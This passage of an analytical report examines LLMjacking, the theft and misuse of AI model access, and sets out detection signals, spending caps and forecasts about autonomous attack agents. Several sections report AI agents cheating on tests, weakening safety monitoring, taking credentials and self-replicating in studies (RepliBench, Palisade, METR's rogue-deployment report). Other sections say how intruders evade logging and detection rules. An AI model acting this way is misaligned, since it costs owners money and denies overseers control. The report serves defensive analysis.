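which passes 50% once p reaches about 6.7%. A model could clear that bar while failing more than nine times out of ten. For some tasks this hardly matters, because an agent can quietly try again. A bank that sees nine failed identity checks from the same applicant will probably not allow a tenth.

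The tasks also tested one ability at a time, but an agent that needed to support itself would have to use them in sequence. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all five without a failure is about 3%. Recovering from errors improves those odds considerably, and the agents in the six-hour campaign did this well.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests took place in simplified, controlled settings, so the 60% figure doesn't measure a model's chance of replicating itself on the open internet. The tested models are also more than a year old, and the strongest current models are much better at long tasks, so the 2025 scores are best treated as a lower bound on what those models can do under the same conditions.

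*AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025) describes Anthropic's test of a more direct way for agents to get money. A smart contract is a blockchain program that holds funds and pays them out by fixed rules, so a flaw in it can let a stranger take the money. The test ran in simulation, so nobody lost any funds. Three models, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, produced attacks worth a combined $4.6 million. Thieves had robbed the same contracts in real life, but only after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have remembered how those thefts worked.

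Those contracts were known to have exploitable flaws. In a harder test, two of the models searched 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. They found two new flaws and wrote attacks that would have brought in $3,694. Running GPT-5 for the search cost $3,476, which would have left a profit of $218, or about 6%.

At that margin, the theft is barely worth the trouble for someone who pays for their own model. With a hijacked key, the key's owner pays the $3,476 and the thief keeps the whole $3,694 as profit. Cheaper and better models have presumably raised the margin for paying customers since then, but the comparison shows how stolen model access can make a barely profitable crime worthwhile.

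In some respects, the live cases of 2026 go further than these tests. RepliBench tested whether a model could acquire what it needs in an artificial setting, while agents working for a criminal collected thousands of real credentials from inside a company's cloud. But the person behind those agents had already broken in and written their playbooks, so the evidence doesn't show that a model could reach the same position starting with nothing, which is the harder claim RepliBench was built to examine.

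Identity checks gave models the most trouble in RepliBench, but they matter less to an agent that uses stolen access. A new customer may have to show a passport and their face before renting many processors, while an agent with someone else's cloud credential uses an account whose owner has already done so.

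## How hijacking is detected and limited

Identity checks happen when a customer opens an account, so they don't stop someone who takes it over later. Catching that person depends on monitoring the account while it is in use. The owner can watch for unexpected spending and changes in the account. The provider can compare traffic across all its customers, and whoever runs the model server can read the requests.

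### What the owner can see

Most owners already have one signal of hijacking in their spending. Auth0's *LLMjacking and the Hidden Cost of a Stolen API Key* (2026) expects a billing alert to be the first sign, because most thieves will use as much as they can before someone cuts them off. It says an owner might not notice a thief who uses a little at a time. It recommends measuring normal use first, including regular peaks such as the end of the month, and then investigating departures from it. Auth0, which sells login software, gives no figures for how well this works.

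Spending alerts also miss the testing that comes before an expensive theft. Marc David (2026) writes in *LLMjacking: Why Cheap Unlimited AI Is a Red Flag* that one group in Google's report checked stolen keys by asking for a single token of output, and that the victim's detection tools missed it. One output token costs two thousandths of a cent at Claude Opus 5.5 prices. A theft of free credits, like the one METR suffered, may never produce a bill.

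Billing data is sometimes wrong. *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (Dina, 2026) describes a pricing error in July 2026 that produced estimates as high as $2.5 trillion. One customer who owed 19 cents got an estimate of $2.5 billion. Nobody would have mistaken that for theft, but an automatic shutoff connected to the estimates could have taken working services offline.

Changes to the account, such as a newly activated model service, can give an earlier warning than the bill. They are weaker evidence of hijacking at a company whose teams try new models and create new keys every week.

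Checks for unfamiliar locations catch a thief who connects directly from another country, but miss one who rents a connection through a household near the victim, or who works from inside the victim's own cloud, as the agents in the six-hour campaign did. They also produce false alarms, for instance when an employee travels or an application moves to another data center. Lists of known bad addresses have gaps too. When Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoys to run attack tools and similar agents, services such as VirusTotal had not flagged any of their addresses as malicious.

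All of these signals depend on logs, which intruders try to control. In 2024 Sysdig saw intruders switch off the detailed log of prompts and answers on Amazon's model service. The standard account log kept running and recorded the switch-off, which is a good trigger for an alert. Detection rules can also go out of date. When Amazon added a new way to send requests to models, intruders were using it within 30 days. Those requests appeared in the log under a different name, so a rule that looked only for the old name would have missed them.

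### What the provider can see

A provider can find connections between accounts that look ordinary individually. Fake accounts may share a payment card, a device or a sign-up pattern, or send similar questions on the same schedule. For example, the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies would have been hard to spot one at a time.

Stolen keys can leave a similar trace. If a relay uses the keys of 40 unrelated companies from the same few addresses, the provider could notice the overlap, while each company would see only an unfamiliar address in its own records. Looking for this overlap would be most useful against the pooled keys that LLM mixers sell, but would do little against a thief who uses one key privately.

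Shared traffic also has innocent explanations. Many software companies let customers supply their own model keys and then send everyone's requests from the same servers, which looks much like a relay to the provider. Blocking every shared address would cut off a lot of paying customers, and relay operators can get around such a block by spreading their traffic over many addresses.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well providers do this, because they can't see how many stolen keys providers catch or how long it takes. Providers also have mixed incentives. A provider earns money from stolen use if the victim pays the bill, but it has to handle the disputes, and if it forgives the charge, it isn't paid for the processor time used.

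### What the operator of a model server can see

The operator of a model server can learn far more from an agent's requests than from a bill, because every request includes the agent's instructions and list of tools. A single request may show what the agent is, what it can do and whom it is attacking.

Zenity Labs recommends looking for unusually large requests, long lists of tools, the vocabulary of hacking software, and instructions that forbid the model to refuse. Requests for models the server doesn't host and any use of a placeholder key are also signs of hijacking.

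These checks are best at detecting attack agents. A hijacker who wants an erotic story or help with homework sends requests much like anyone else's, and a company's own security team may use the same hacking tools as a criminal. Searching for known phrases will also miss a tool whose author has reworded them. Zenity's evidence comes from three operators caught on decoys, where every visitor was an intruder, so it can't show how many false alarms the same checks would raise on a busy company server.

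Reading requests reduces privacy, because the same logs hold employees' and customers' prompts. Some companies will reasonably decide not to keep these logs. If a server isn't meant for public use, requiring a login and taking it off the public internet removes most of the risk of hijacking.

### Secret scanning and decoy keys

Secret scanning looks for keys that have ended up where they shouldn't be. Many providers give their keys a recognizable format, so a program can search code for matching strings. According to Auth0, GitHub's "push protection" is on by default and blocks code containing a secret before it reaches the repository. Auth0 warns that some secrets still get through and says the owner should replace them.

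Scanning catches keys that developers paste into programs and forget about. It doesn't help when an infostealer copies a key from a laptop, or when an intruder takes one from a running machine, as happened to METR. Keys without a distinctive format are harder to recognize. A scanner might also ignore the Google Maps keys involved in some of the disputed Gemini bills, because those keys were meant to be public.

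The dead keys that Fishbein found on VirusTotal are the closest thing to a measurement of how well scanning works, but they may have stopped working because of their age rather than because of scanning. To measure scanning properly, a researcher would have to plant working keys in public places and record how long each one kept working and whether a thief or the provider found it first.

A decoy key is one that an owner plants for a thief to find. It looks real but gives access to nothing of value, and any attempt to use it sends an alert. No application needs the key, so false alarms should be rare, though a company's own security scanner might set one off. An owner could put a decoy among the provider keys in a gateway's database, for example, or in a private code repository.

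Decoys work best against intruders who collect every key and test them all, such as the testers in the resale trade and the agents that gathered thousands of credentials in under six hours. They don't catch a thief who takes only the key they came for, or a stranger who persuades an agent to do some work, which doesn't involve copying a key. The owner also can't tell from a decoy's alert which real keys the thief has copied, so they have to replace every key stored in the same place. Published detection rates for decoy keys in LLMjacking cases are hard to find, and the main arguments for using decoys are that they are cheap and that almost nobody has an innocent reason to use one.

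### Why agents are harder to watch

Unusual spending is easiest to detect when normal spending is steady. Agents make spending irregular because one task may take three steps and the next may take 300. According to *A billing alert is not a spending limit* (Heaton, 2026), Google made this point when it announced its new cost controls, explaining that a short prompt can set off a long chain of work. *AWS re:Invent* (Goldstuck, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, thinks unpredictable bills are holding back the adoption of autonomous agents. Garman was introducing products meant to fix this, but customers who can't predict their normal bills will also have trouble spotting charges caused by hijacking.

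Suppose a company's agents cost between $200 and $4,000 a day, depending on the work. A thief who takes $300 a day will be hard to notice within that range. An alert set at $4,500 in daily spending would almost never go off by mistake, but it would let the thief take more than $100,000 a year. An alert set at $1,000 would go off on many ordinary busy days.

The agent's individual steps may not reveal hijacking either. When an agent runs an evaluation for an outsider, it uses the right key, from the right machine, to call a model it calls every day. The owner needs to know who requested the work and who received the result, but most billing records contain neither. Defenses such as ResGate check the requester's permissions before the work starts, which requires a reliable way to identify the requester.

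Reviewing whole sessions can recover some of the missing context. In the study of malicious tools that made agents answer extra questions, a reviewing model caught 96% of the attacks in its best-documented setup and wrongly flagged about 5% of clean sessions. The rarer the attacks are, the more false alarms the reviewer will raise for each one it finds. If one session in 1,000 is hijacked, it will raise about 50 false alarms per detected attack.

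### Why most alerts are false

The same arithmetic applies to stolen keys. Suppose a large company or a provider monitors 10,000 keys, 5 of which are stolen, using a detector that catches 90% of stolen keys and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative, but a 1% false positive rate would be respectable for such a detector.

- Stolen keys flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- Other keys flagged: 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100
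- Total alerts: about 104

Only 4 or 5 of the 104 alerts, or about 4%, are real. In general, if s of N keys are stolen and the detector catches a share d of them and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of alerts that are real is

sd ÷ (sd + (N − s)f)

Because so few keys are stolen, the false-alarm rate f matters much more than the detection rate d. With f unchanged, a detector that caught all five thefts would still raise 100 false alarms. One that caught 90% of thefts but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other keys would raise about 10, and nearly a third of its alerts would be real.

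Requiring two warning signs before raising an alert is a common way to lower f. If a second signal had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, the pair would raise about one false alarm and still catch four of the five thefts. Real signals are seldom that independent. For example, a team launching a product may activate a model, create keys and triple its spending in the same week.

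False alarms also limit how a provider can respond. Automatically canceling every flagged key would interrupt about 100 legitimate applications to stop 4 or 5 thefts. Having people review the alerts first is safer but slower. At 15 minutes each, 104 alerts take 26 hours of work, during which the thieves keep spending. A provider could instead slow requests from a suspicious key until its owner confirms the use.

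### Limiting the loss without detecting the thief

Some controls work even if nobody recognizes the theft. The loss from a stolen key is roughly

loss = spending rate × (time to notice + time to revoke), up to any cap

Google's largest published case implies a rate of at most $125,000 an hour. At that rate, 90 minutes of hijacking would cost $187,500. An enforced daily cap of $5,000 would limit the day's loss to that amount.

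How quickly the cap is enforced matters a lot. A thief spending at that rate would reach $5,000 in 2.4 minutes. If the cap took effect ten minutes late, the thief would spend about another $20,800, for a total of almost $26,000. That is still far less than $187,500, but about five times the limit the owner chose. The cap works better against slower thefts. METR lost about $29,000 worth of usage a day for three weeks. A $5,000 daily cap would have reduced the total from $600,000 to about $105,000, even if the theft had lasted as long.

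A cap has to be higher than the owner's heaviest use, or it will stop legitimate work. That leaves room for a thief, especially at an organization like METR that regularly runs large evaluations. Heaton recommends giving each automated tool its own key and limit, so that a thief who steals one key can't spend the whole company's allowance. Separate keys also make detection easier, because a jump in one small application's use is more visible than the same jump in a company-wide total.

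Quotas limit the spending rate, the other part of the formula. Google's report recommends quotas for each model, according to Sugue, and an owner can set a very low one for expensive video models it never uses. Convective's *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit* also recommends locking accounts to the cloud regions they need. If the owner needed only one region, this would cut the losses in Sysdig's four-region worst case by three quarters.

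Quotas can also take effect late. In the forum post *User defined quotas seem to be delayed*, a Google customer describes limiting a search tool to 166 requests a day to stay near 5,000 a month. Requests kept succeeding well past the limit, although the counter was rising. This is a single report, and a wrong setting may have been the cause, but owners should test a quota before relying on it.

Providers set some limits themselves. In June 2026 Google documented rate limits for its Gemini API that depend on how much a customer has spent, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026). These limits protect new and small customers best, because Google moves accounts to higher tiers as they get older and spend more. A key stolen from an established company may still allow very heavy use.

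### Narrower keys and stronger logins

An owner can restrict a key to certain models or operations, or to requests from the company's own servers, so a thief who copies it may be unable to use it at all, or may get only a cheap model. Restricting the key to its intended service would also have prevented the problem reported by the family tire shop in Brazil, whose key for maps could run up charges on Gemini. Restrictions don't help when a stranger persuades the agent to do the stranger's work, because the agent has permission to use the key that way.

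Short-lived credentials expire after a set time, often an hour or less. An application proves its identity to the cloud platform and receives a temporary credential, so developers have no permanent key to leave in a public repository. SecurityBrief reports that Google Cloud recommends this "keyless" approach where possible. A credential found in month-old code would no longer work. But a victim could lose $125,000 in an hour at the highest rate, and an intruder who still controls the machine can collect the next credential when the old one expires.

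Strong login checks make it harder to take over an account with a stolen password. Google's report recommends phishing-resistant checks, such as a physical security key that won't work on a fake website. But these checks protect the login, and thieves also steal the tokens and sessions issued after it. David describes how UNC6993, the group that enabled model services in victims' cloud projects, ran a page posing as a portal for joining a group of AI users. The page got people to paste in an access token from the real service, which let the group skip both the password and the second check, so a stronger second check would not have stopped it. According to SecurityBrief, Google also advises tying session credentials to one device, which would make a copied browser session much less useful elsewhere.

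### Which caps stop the spending

For years, large cloud providers mostly offered alerts. Heaton gives the example of a warning email that arrives at midnight on a Saturday and isn't read until Monday, while the charges keep growing. That changed in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and Google introduced five new spending controls between June 18 and August 26, according to a count by the software company Torii. Among these, Anthropic released a tool on July 2 for managing enterprise customers' Claude spending limits, and OpenAI brought back hard limits for API projects and organizations on July 22.

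The controls differ in what they stop and how fast.

| Control | What happens at the limit | How quickly | Who pays for spending over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Budgets alerts | The owner gets a warning | Cost data updates up to three times a day | The customer |
| AWS spend limits | AWS pauses the whole project | AWS gives no figure | Apparently AWS |
| Amazon Bedrock Gateway budgets | The gateway blocks the request | Before the request reaches the model | Little or no excess expected |
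| Google Cloud spend caps | Google pauses one service in one project | Within minutes for AI services | The customer |
| Gemini API project caps | Google stops the project's use of the API | After about 10 minutes | The customer |
| OpenAI hard limits | OpenAI stops API traffic | Not instantly | The customer |

AWS appears in the table three times because its position is confusing. It documents a hard limit, although Convective was still telling readers on December 4, 2026 that AWS doesn't sell one. AWS has released the limit only to a limited number of customers and designed it mainly for experiments and learning, so most customers still depend on Budgets, which Convective calls a smoke alarm. An owner can set up an automatic block that starts when a budget alert arrives, but the alert can't arrive until the spending data updates. If updates are eight hours apart, a thief spending $125,000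 an hour can take $1 million between them.

Amazon's newest control may be better suited to limiting hijacking. On December 1, 2026, AWS announced gateway budgets for Bedrock, the service through which its customers reach models. Kelly (2026) writes in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* that administrators can set a dollar limit for each user or group and block spending when someone reaches it. According to a Chinese-language AWS announcement, the gateway applies the budget before a request reaches the model, which avoids the wait for billing data. The budget presumably covers only requests that go through the gateway, so a thief with broad cloud credentials might be able to reach the models directly unless the company has blocked that route.

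Google's caps left their trial period in November 2026, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). They cover four services, including the Gemini API and Google's platform for building agents. Each cap is monthly and covers one service in one project, so a customer can't set the $5,000 daily cap in the example above. A company with 50 projects would need at least 50 caps to cover a single service across all of them. The caps also don't stop charges for ordinary rented machines, so they might not stop intruders who rent processors in a victim's account to run their own models.

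Google calculates spending at list price, ignoring credits and discounts, so some customers will reach the cap before they have paid that amount. This helps detect theft, because a thief's usage still counts toward the cap when free credits cover it.

Many AI providers sell prepaid credit, which gives smaller customers a simpler way to limit losses. If they turn off automatic top-ups, they can lose only the remaining balance, which Heaton considers equivalent to a hard cap.

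### Who pays for the delay

Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts the delay in enforcing a spending cap at about 10 minutes and makes users responsible for charges during that time. For Danan, who was charged $5,000 in five minutes, ten more minutes at the same rate would have cost another $10,000. Victims can still ask for a refund, but Google decides each case, and its past decisions have varied.

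Unlike Google, AWS seems to absorb at least some of the cost of usage beyond its new limit. It describes the limit as the most a customer will pay for a project in a month, before tax. When a customer restarts a paused project, AWS counts "any usage that was not charged" in setting the new minimum limit. If AWS does absorb some of this cost, it has a financial reason, which Google lacks, to enforce its limit quickly. The AWS documentation doesn't explain how the limit would apply to a disputed theft.

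Late billing data also makes it hard for a victim to tell whether the theft has ended. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes after the developer had deleted every API key. The new charges may have been for earlier requests that Google's system had only just processed, but a victim can't rule out from the bill alone that the deletion had not taken effect or that someone had another way in.

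### What a cap costs the owner

In Heaton's view, an owner who sets a cap is deciding whether an outage or a larger bill would be worse. Heaton would let a prototype stop at its cap but keep a shop's website running on its busiest day, with an alert sent to someone who can act. AWS calls reaching its limit "a disruptive experience."

When a cap cuts off access to a model, the interruption is worse for agents because their tasks take many requests. Google lets requests that are already running finish, so an agent gets its current reply but can't make the next call, and a long job stops partway. By then the agent may have charged a customer's card without recording the order, or moved only half of a set of files. Auth0 points out that other automated work that depends on the same model stops too. A thief can cause all this by using up the allowance, so a cap may limit the financial loss but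 interrupt the service.

Under Google Cloud's rules, once someone lifts a spending cap by hand, it won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount. An owner who hurries to restart a stopped agent without finding out why it overspent could remove the protection while the thief still has the key. If the owner does nothing, the cap resets at the start of the next month and everyone regains access, including the thief.

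Some AWS controls can do lasting damage. An optional setting pauses the most expensive resources about four days before a project is forecast to reach its spending limit. If one of them is a customized model running on reserved capacity, AWS deletes the model's weights, and the owner has to train it again. AWS also permanently deletes a paused project's data if the owner takes no action for 90 days. Because the early setting relies on a forecast, it may do little to limit a theft that uses up the month's budget in an afternoon.

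Some customers would rather have no cap. When Google announced limits on Gemini API accounts starting in April 2026, a customer named Donald complained on the company's developer forum about the warning of service disruption and asked why Google couldn't "just charge us and let us pay." That position is sensible for a business that loses more from an hour's outage than from a day's theft, but it becomes less so as the possible theft grows, because few companies could comfortably absorb losses of $100,000 a day.

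Owners can soften the interruption by having an agent save its progress often and stop accepting new tasks while it still has enough budget to finish the current one. The final limit should be somewhere the agent can't change it, since OpenAI has reported agents weakening safety monitoring that they believed they had permission to alter. AWS is testing a service for this purpose called Greenlight, which Faisal (2026), in *AWS re:Invent*, describes as a way for companies to write plain-language rules that an agent can't change. Such rules could keep an agent from emptying a budget, but a stranger who persuaded it to do a small, permitted job would still get the work at the owner's expense.

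## What the record forecasts for agents with budgets, tools and cloud access

A company that gives an agent a budget and permissions is making an assumption about what attackers will be able to do with them. Security companies and AI researchers have published relevant forecasts, some about ordinary crime over the next year or two and others about agents that escape human control. The incidents of 2024 to 2026 support some of these forecasts much more than others.

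### What the forecasters expect

Google expects criminals to "increasingly prioritize" LLMjacking over other kinds of resource theft, according to TechRadar. Muncaster reports that Google expects them to prefer it to cryptojacking. Neither report gives a date or a figure, so the forecast is hard to disprove. Criminals could turn toward LLMjacking for years while cryptojacking remained more common. Sysdig goes further and says that "LLMjacking is the new cryptomining." Google also expects that as companies put stronger models and agents into production, criminals will automate their search for exposed keys and attack the gateways that store them.

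John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, is more concerned with what thieves do with the access. He told Sugue that attackers want "a scale advantage over defenders" and get it from agentic tools and from tokens stolen from third parties. The cheap autonomous attacks he warned about would combine the two, because stolen access makes agents cheap to run. His warning is conditional, since he said companies could help prevent these attacks by securing their models.

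Zenity Labs compares hijacked model servers to botnets and asks how owners can be sure their own models aren't taking part in attacks. It expects that "the next dangerous attack campaigns won't be operated by humans."

*Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a much bolder prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a September 2026 essay, he said a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He also warned that a botnet of AI agents could cause billions of dollars in damage.

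In 2024, METR, the nonprofit that lost $600,000 worth of model credits to a thief, published a threat model called "rogue replication" on the narrower question of whether AI agents could pay for their own computing power. It has more recently studied agents inside AI companies, where computing power is already readily available.

### How well the comparisons with mining and botnets hold up

LLMjacking may already cost a victim more in a single day than cryptojacking does, given the six-figure daily charges Mandiant has seen. It is less clear which earns the thief more, because a thief has to find buyers for stolen model calls and sell them at a fraction of their price, while mined coins have a ready market.

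LLMjacking and mining don't have to compete. The agent that Symantec captured was supposed to run on hijacked models and install miners on other people's machines. If such agents become common, both crimes could grow together, and Google would be wrong that LLMjacking's growth displaces mining.

Zenity's comparison with botnets fits in that the owners are unsuspecting, but it is weaker on persistence. A machine in a botnet runs malware that keeps contacting its controller, while an open model server usually keeps nothing of the hijacker's agent between requests. If the hijackers have only sent requests, the owner can therefore shut them out by adding a login, without having to clean the machine.

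Attackers can overwhelm a website by having ten thousand weak computers send it traffic at once, but they wouldn't get an agent capable of breaking into a well-defended bank by combining ten thousand weak models. Those models could run many simple agents, which might be useful for checking a large number of targets.

Symantec's case makes the comparison less hypothetical. According to Markovic, the agent had a tool for controlling a botnet, though the capture shows only what the operators wanted to build.

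### From human thieves to agents doing the same work

*Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) describes newer attack programs in which a person supplies a target and an objective, and a planning agent assigns tasks to other agents. Those agents look for weaknesses and change their IP address if a security system blocks them. Real cases support parts of this description, but some steps of a resource theft are more automated than others.

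| Step | Who or what did it in published cases |
|---|---|
| Choosing the aim | People, in all the criminal cases |
| Getting into the first system | Often people, though agents running on CAIRN got in through an unknown flaw and Google believes exploit_agent works unaided |
| Collecting credentials | Agents, which gathered thousands in under six hours |
| Testing credentials | Software, some of it driven by AI |
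| Changing the victim's account | Intruders, perhaps using scripts |
| Selling access and collecting the money | People running shops |

The evidence of automation is strongest in the middle rows of the table. Each row draws on different cases, so the table as a whole does not describe one system that did everything. No published case shows an agent that broke into a company, took its model access, sold that access and collected the payment.

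However, thieves have begun to run agents on stolen access inside real companies. TechRadar's coverage of Google's LLMjacking report describes an intruder who used a victim's access to enable agents and installed a backdoor that queried a model about its instructions and then ran commands on the machine. This case supports Hultquist's warning better than a decoy can, because the victim was real. TechRadar doesn't report what the agents accomplished.

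The steps that still need a person limit how much the number of attacks can grow. Suppose agents take over a share p of the human hours that each attack requires. If nothing else holds the operator back, the number of attacks one person can run rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − p)

If AI automates 80% of the hours an attack takes, the same people working the same hours can carry out 5 times as many attacks. At 90% they can carry out 10 times as many, and at 99%, 100 times as many. Anthropic estimated that AI automated 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign, which would imply five to ten times as many attacks if the estimate referred to hours of work, but it isn't clear that it did. A "deluge" of attacks would probably require automating most of the remaining human work.

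People who steal model access may not be limited by how much of it they can resell. Resellers have to find customers and keep them satisfied, which is unnecessary if a thief's own agents can use all the stolen tokens. The resale market could then shrink while harm to third parties grew, contrary to Google's forecast that the market will grow.

The inference from human thieves to agents is therefore well supported for searching, collecting and testing, and plausible for break-ins through known flaws. The evidence is thin for the whole operation, from choosing victims to getting paid.

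### From stolen keys to an agent's own permissions

In the ResourceHijackBench tests, agents used their owners' resources for an attacker 70% to 90% of the time when the attacker asked them to do the work rather than hand over a key. If agents deployed in companies complied at the same rate, attackers might no longer need to steal keys.

It doesn't carry over directly, because the rate applies only after an attacker has reached a suitable agent. A rough estimate of the share of deployed agents at risk would be

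share a stranger can reach × share of those holding something valuable × share of those acting without approval × share of those that comply

The laboratory tests measured only the compliance rate, which was 84%. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of agents accepted messages from strangers, a fifth of those held something worth taking, and half of those acted without approval. If 84% of the remaining agents complied, attacks would succeed against about 0.4% of all agents. A very high success rate in the laboratory is therefore compatible with a low overall risk. That risk would rise quickly if companies connected more agents to public channels, even if the models stayed the same.

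Strangers have gotten coding help from Chipotle's chatbot and sent heavy traffic to Vercel's, and someone used Grok's public replies to move money out of a wallet. These agents were public by design, though, and the chatbots mostly gave away text. Public reports don't include a confirmed case of a stranger persuading a company's internal agent to run a long job on the company's processors.

That absence is only weak evidence of safety, because the owner of a hijacked agent might never recognize the misuse. On the other hand, an attacker who wanted processors in 2026 could find stolen keys and open servers without having to manipulate an agent, so criminals have little reason to switch while those older methods work.

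Google's forecast is consistent with this. Google expects the spread of agents to encourage attacks, but the attacks it describes are on exposed keys and the software that routes requests. The forecast therefore doesn't support the claim that strangers will soon persuade agents to mine coins or train models. The laboratory results are a good reason to restrict who can give an agent instructions, but they don't yet support an estimate of how often this kind of hijacking happens.

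### From directed agents to agents that sustain themselves

A criminal's agent stops when the criminal loses interest or runs out of access. To sustain itself, an agent would need to keep replacing lost access without help for as long as owners and providers worked against it.

The difficulty depends on how long each source of access lasts. Suppose every running copy of an agent gains r new places to run each day, and each place lasts T days before someone closes it. The number of copies grows only if

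r × T > 1

The thief who stole a key from METR kept it for three weeks. If every hijacked source lasted that long, each copy of an agent would need only one successful hijacking every three weeks to replace itself. If owners closed each source within eight hours, each copy would need three a day. The same agent could therefore spread or die out depending on how attentive owners are. This simple model assumes that losses are independent, but a provider could close many accounts at once after recognizing a pattern, or a software update could remove thousands of open servers.

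Quotas make growth even harder, because stolen access with a low limit may not support a second copy. An agent that uses a commercial model through an API has only a set of instructions, some saved notes and a program that sends requests. The provider keeps the weights and can refuse its requests. Stealing another customer's key gets around a closed account, but the agent still depends on the same company's willingness to run the model.

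Open-weight models remove that dependence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study by Palisade Research, three such models broke into test servers and copied themselves there, weights included, and the copies went on to do the same. This answers the objection that no model could complete the whole sequence. But the researchers had set up the servers with known weaknesses, and no owner was trying to stop the copies. The experiment therefore measures ability under favorable conditions and can't supply a realistic value for r or T.

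Hardware requirements would also limit the choice of targets. The smallest model in the study has 27 billion parameters, about two to three times as many as the models SentinelLABS most often found on open Ollama servers. Many of those servers would probably run it too slowly to be useful, or not at all. A stolen cloud account could provide better machines, but large rentals appear on the owner's bill and tend to require a higher quota.

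Nobody has shown that Symantec's captured agent can use even one break-in to support the next, because Symantec's decoy never ran the agent's tools. Sun Media (2026), a Taiwanese outlet, calls the agent self-sustaining and says each successful break-in funds the next attack, but this describes the design loosely. The operators pay nothing for the hijacked model, so it needs no funding, and the coins from mining would presumably go to the people who wrote the instructions. Each break-in might instead supply another model to use.

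### METR's current view

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) covers February 16 to March 16, 2026. It assesses whether agents used inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment," a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the companies monitored these models.

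METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments (unauthorized copies of themselves), but not the means to make them highly robust. A determined effort by the company would probably have removed them. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives an explanation for why an agent might take more computing power. Developers reward models for solving the problem they have been given, or for appearing to, and METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. An agent with this habit might treat a lack of processors as another obstacle to get around, even if it had no wish to survive.

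This is credible evidence because METR saw material that outsiders normally can't. METR acknowledges that companies could withdraw from the exercise without anyone announcing it and could redact private information. It also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These limits are more likely to have softened the findings than exaggerated them.

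But a rogue deployment inside an AI company starts with most of what it needs, because the model's weights and thousands of processors are already there and the agent doesn't have to pay for them. An agent outside would have to find these resources and keep access to them. METR's finding is therefore much more informative about the risk at AI companies than about agents running on stolen keys at a retailer or a bank.

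Ortutay reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials, and that OpenAI agents in a separate incident communicated through a public wiki. Taking credentials and coordinating would both help an agent trying to sustain itself, but these agents, too, were presumably still running on OpenAI's computers, where the company could stop them.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes a scenario that diverges from the better-known *AI 2027* in mid-2026. A related post, *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, explains that uncontrolled replication would begin then, with AIs still too weak to matter much. By early December 2026, developers and security companies had published cases of agents breaking out of tests and of attackers running agents on hijacked models, but no confirmed case of agents multiplying and supporting themselves on the open internet.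 The scenario's timing looks too early, although weak agents spreading among neglected servers might go unnoticed for a while. It was written to explore consequences, so a missed date shouldn't count heavily against it.

### The case for expecting little change

A skeptic can accept every incident in the record and still doubt the forecasts. Much of the recorded use of hijacked models is mundane, such as sexual role-play, homework and chatting from regions the provider doesn't serve. The thieves and resellers are people who want money or free access, the same motives behind pirated software and stolen streaming accounts.

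Companies also know how to block most of the entry routes without new AI research. They can require a login on model servers, keep keys out of public code, install updates and set a spending cap.

Some skeptics say the same about the "rogue" agents at AI companies, which were following people's instructions. Vishal Misra, a computing professor quoted by Ortutay, said the "agents did exactly what they were trained to do" and blamed very lax security around the tests.

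A harder objection is that attackers don't need stolen access. Anyone can download an open-weight model or rent a server, and free accounts are easy to get. Exploit_agent ran partly on its operator's own machines. On this view, autonomous attacks would continue at a somewhat higher cost even if companies ended LLMjacking. The amount of LLMjacking would then be a poor predictor of the number of autonomous attacks to come.

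### What agents change

Agents raise both the value of each credential and the speed at which its owner can lose money. A thief who once could use a stolen key to chat with a model can now use it to run attacks. A 2,000-step run of an attack agent costs about $320, so the $600,000 worth of access taken from METR would pay for nearly 1,900 runs. Few criminals would spend that much of their own money on attacks that mostly fail, so stolen access could lead to more attacks even if it isn't strictly necessary for them.

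This reply works best for attacks that need a leading commercial model and a large number of attempts.

There is good evidence that hijackers can run up charges quickly, although some coverage exaggerates the speed. TechRadar writes that LLMjacking costs can reach six digits in six minutes. At the highest rate implied by Google's published case, $125,000 an hour, six minutes would cost $12,500. Most companies could not respond fast enough to prevent even that loss. But faster theft also draws attention sooner, so agents increase the total loss only if they speed up spending by a larger factor than they shorten the time to detection.

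The speed of agents also weakens the argument that existing security measures are enough. Sabin (2026) points out in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that agents don't need new ways to break in if they can use the familiar ones much faster. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding from Moody's that companies typically take three months to patch vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit, and an available fix does little good until it is installed.

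Misra's point still holds despite this reply, but it isn't very reassuring. An agent that takes credentials because its task seemed to require them causes the same loss as one that takes them for aims of its own. The difference matters for predicting whether an agent would resist being stopped, but public evidence on that question is still limited.

### Budgets

The record clearly supports forecasting that people will steal from AI budgets, because owners have already been billed for such theft. It gives some support to the forecast that strangers will spend an agent's budget by asking it to work for them, mostly through public chatbots. Agents that held cryptocurrency have also lost it, though sometimes because of a compromised dashboard or a technical fault.

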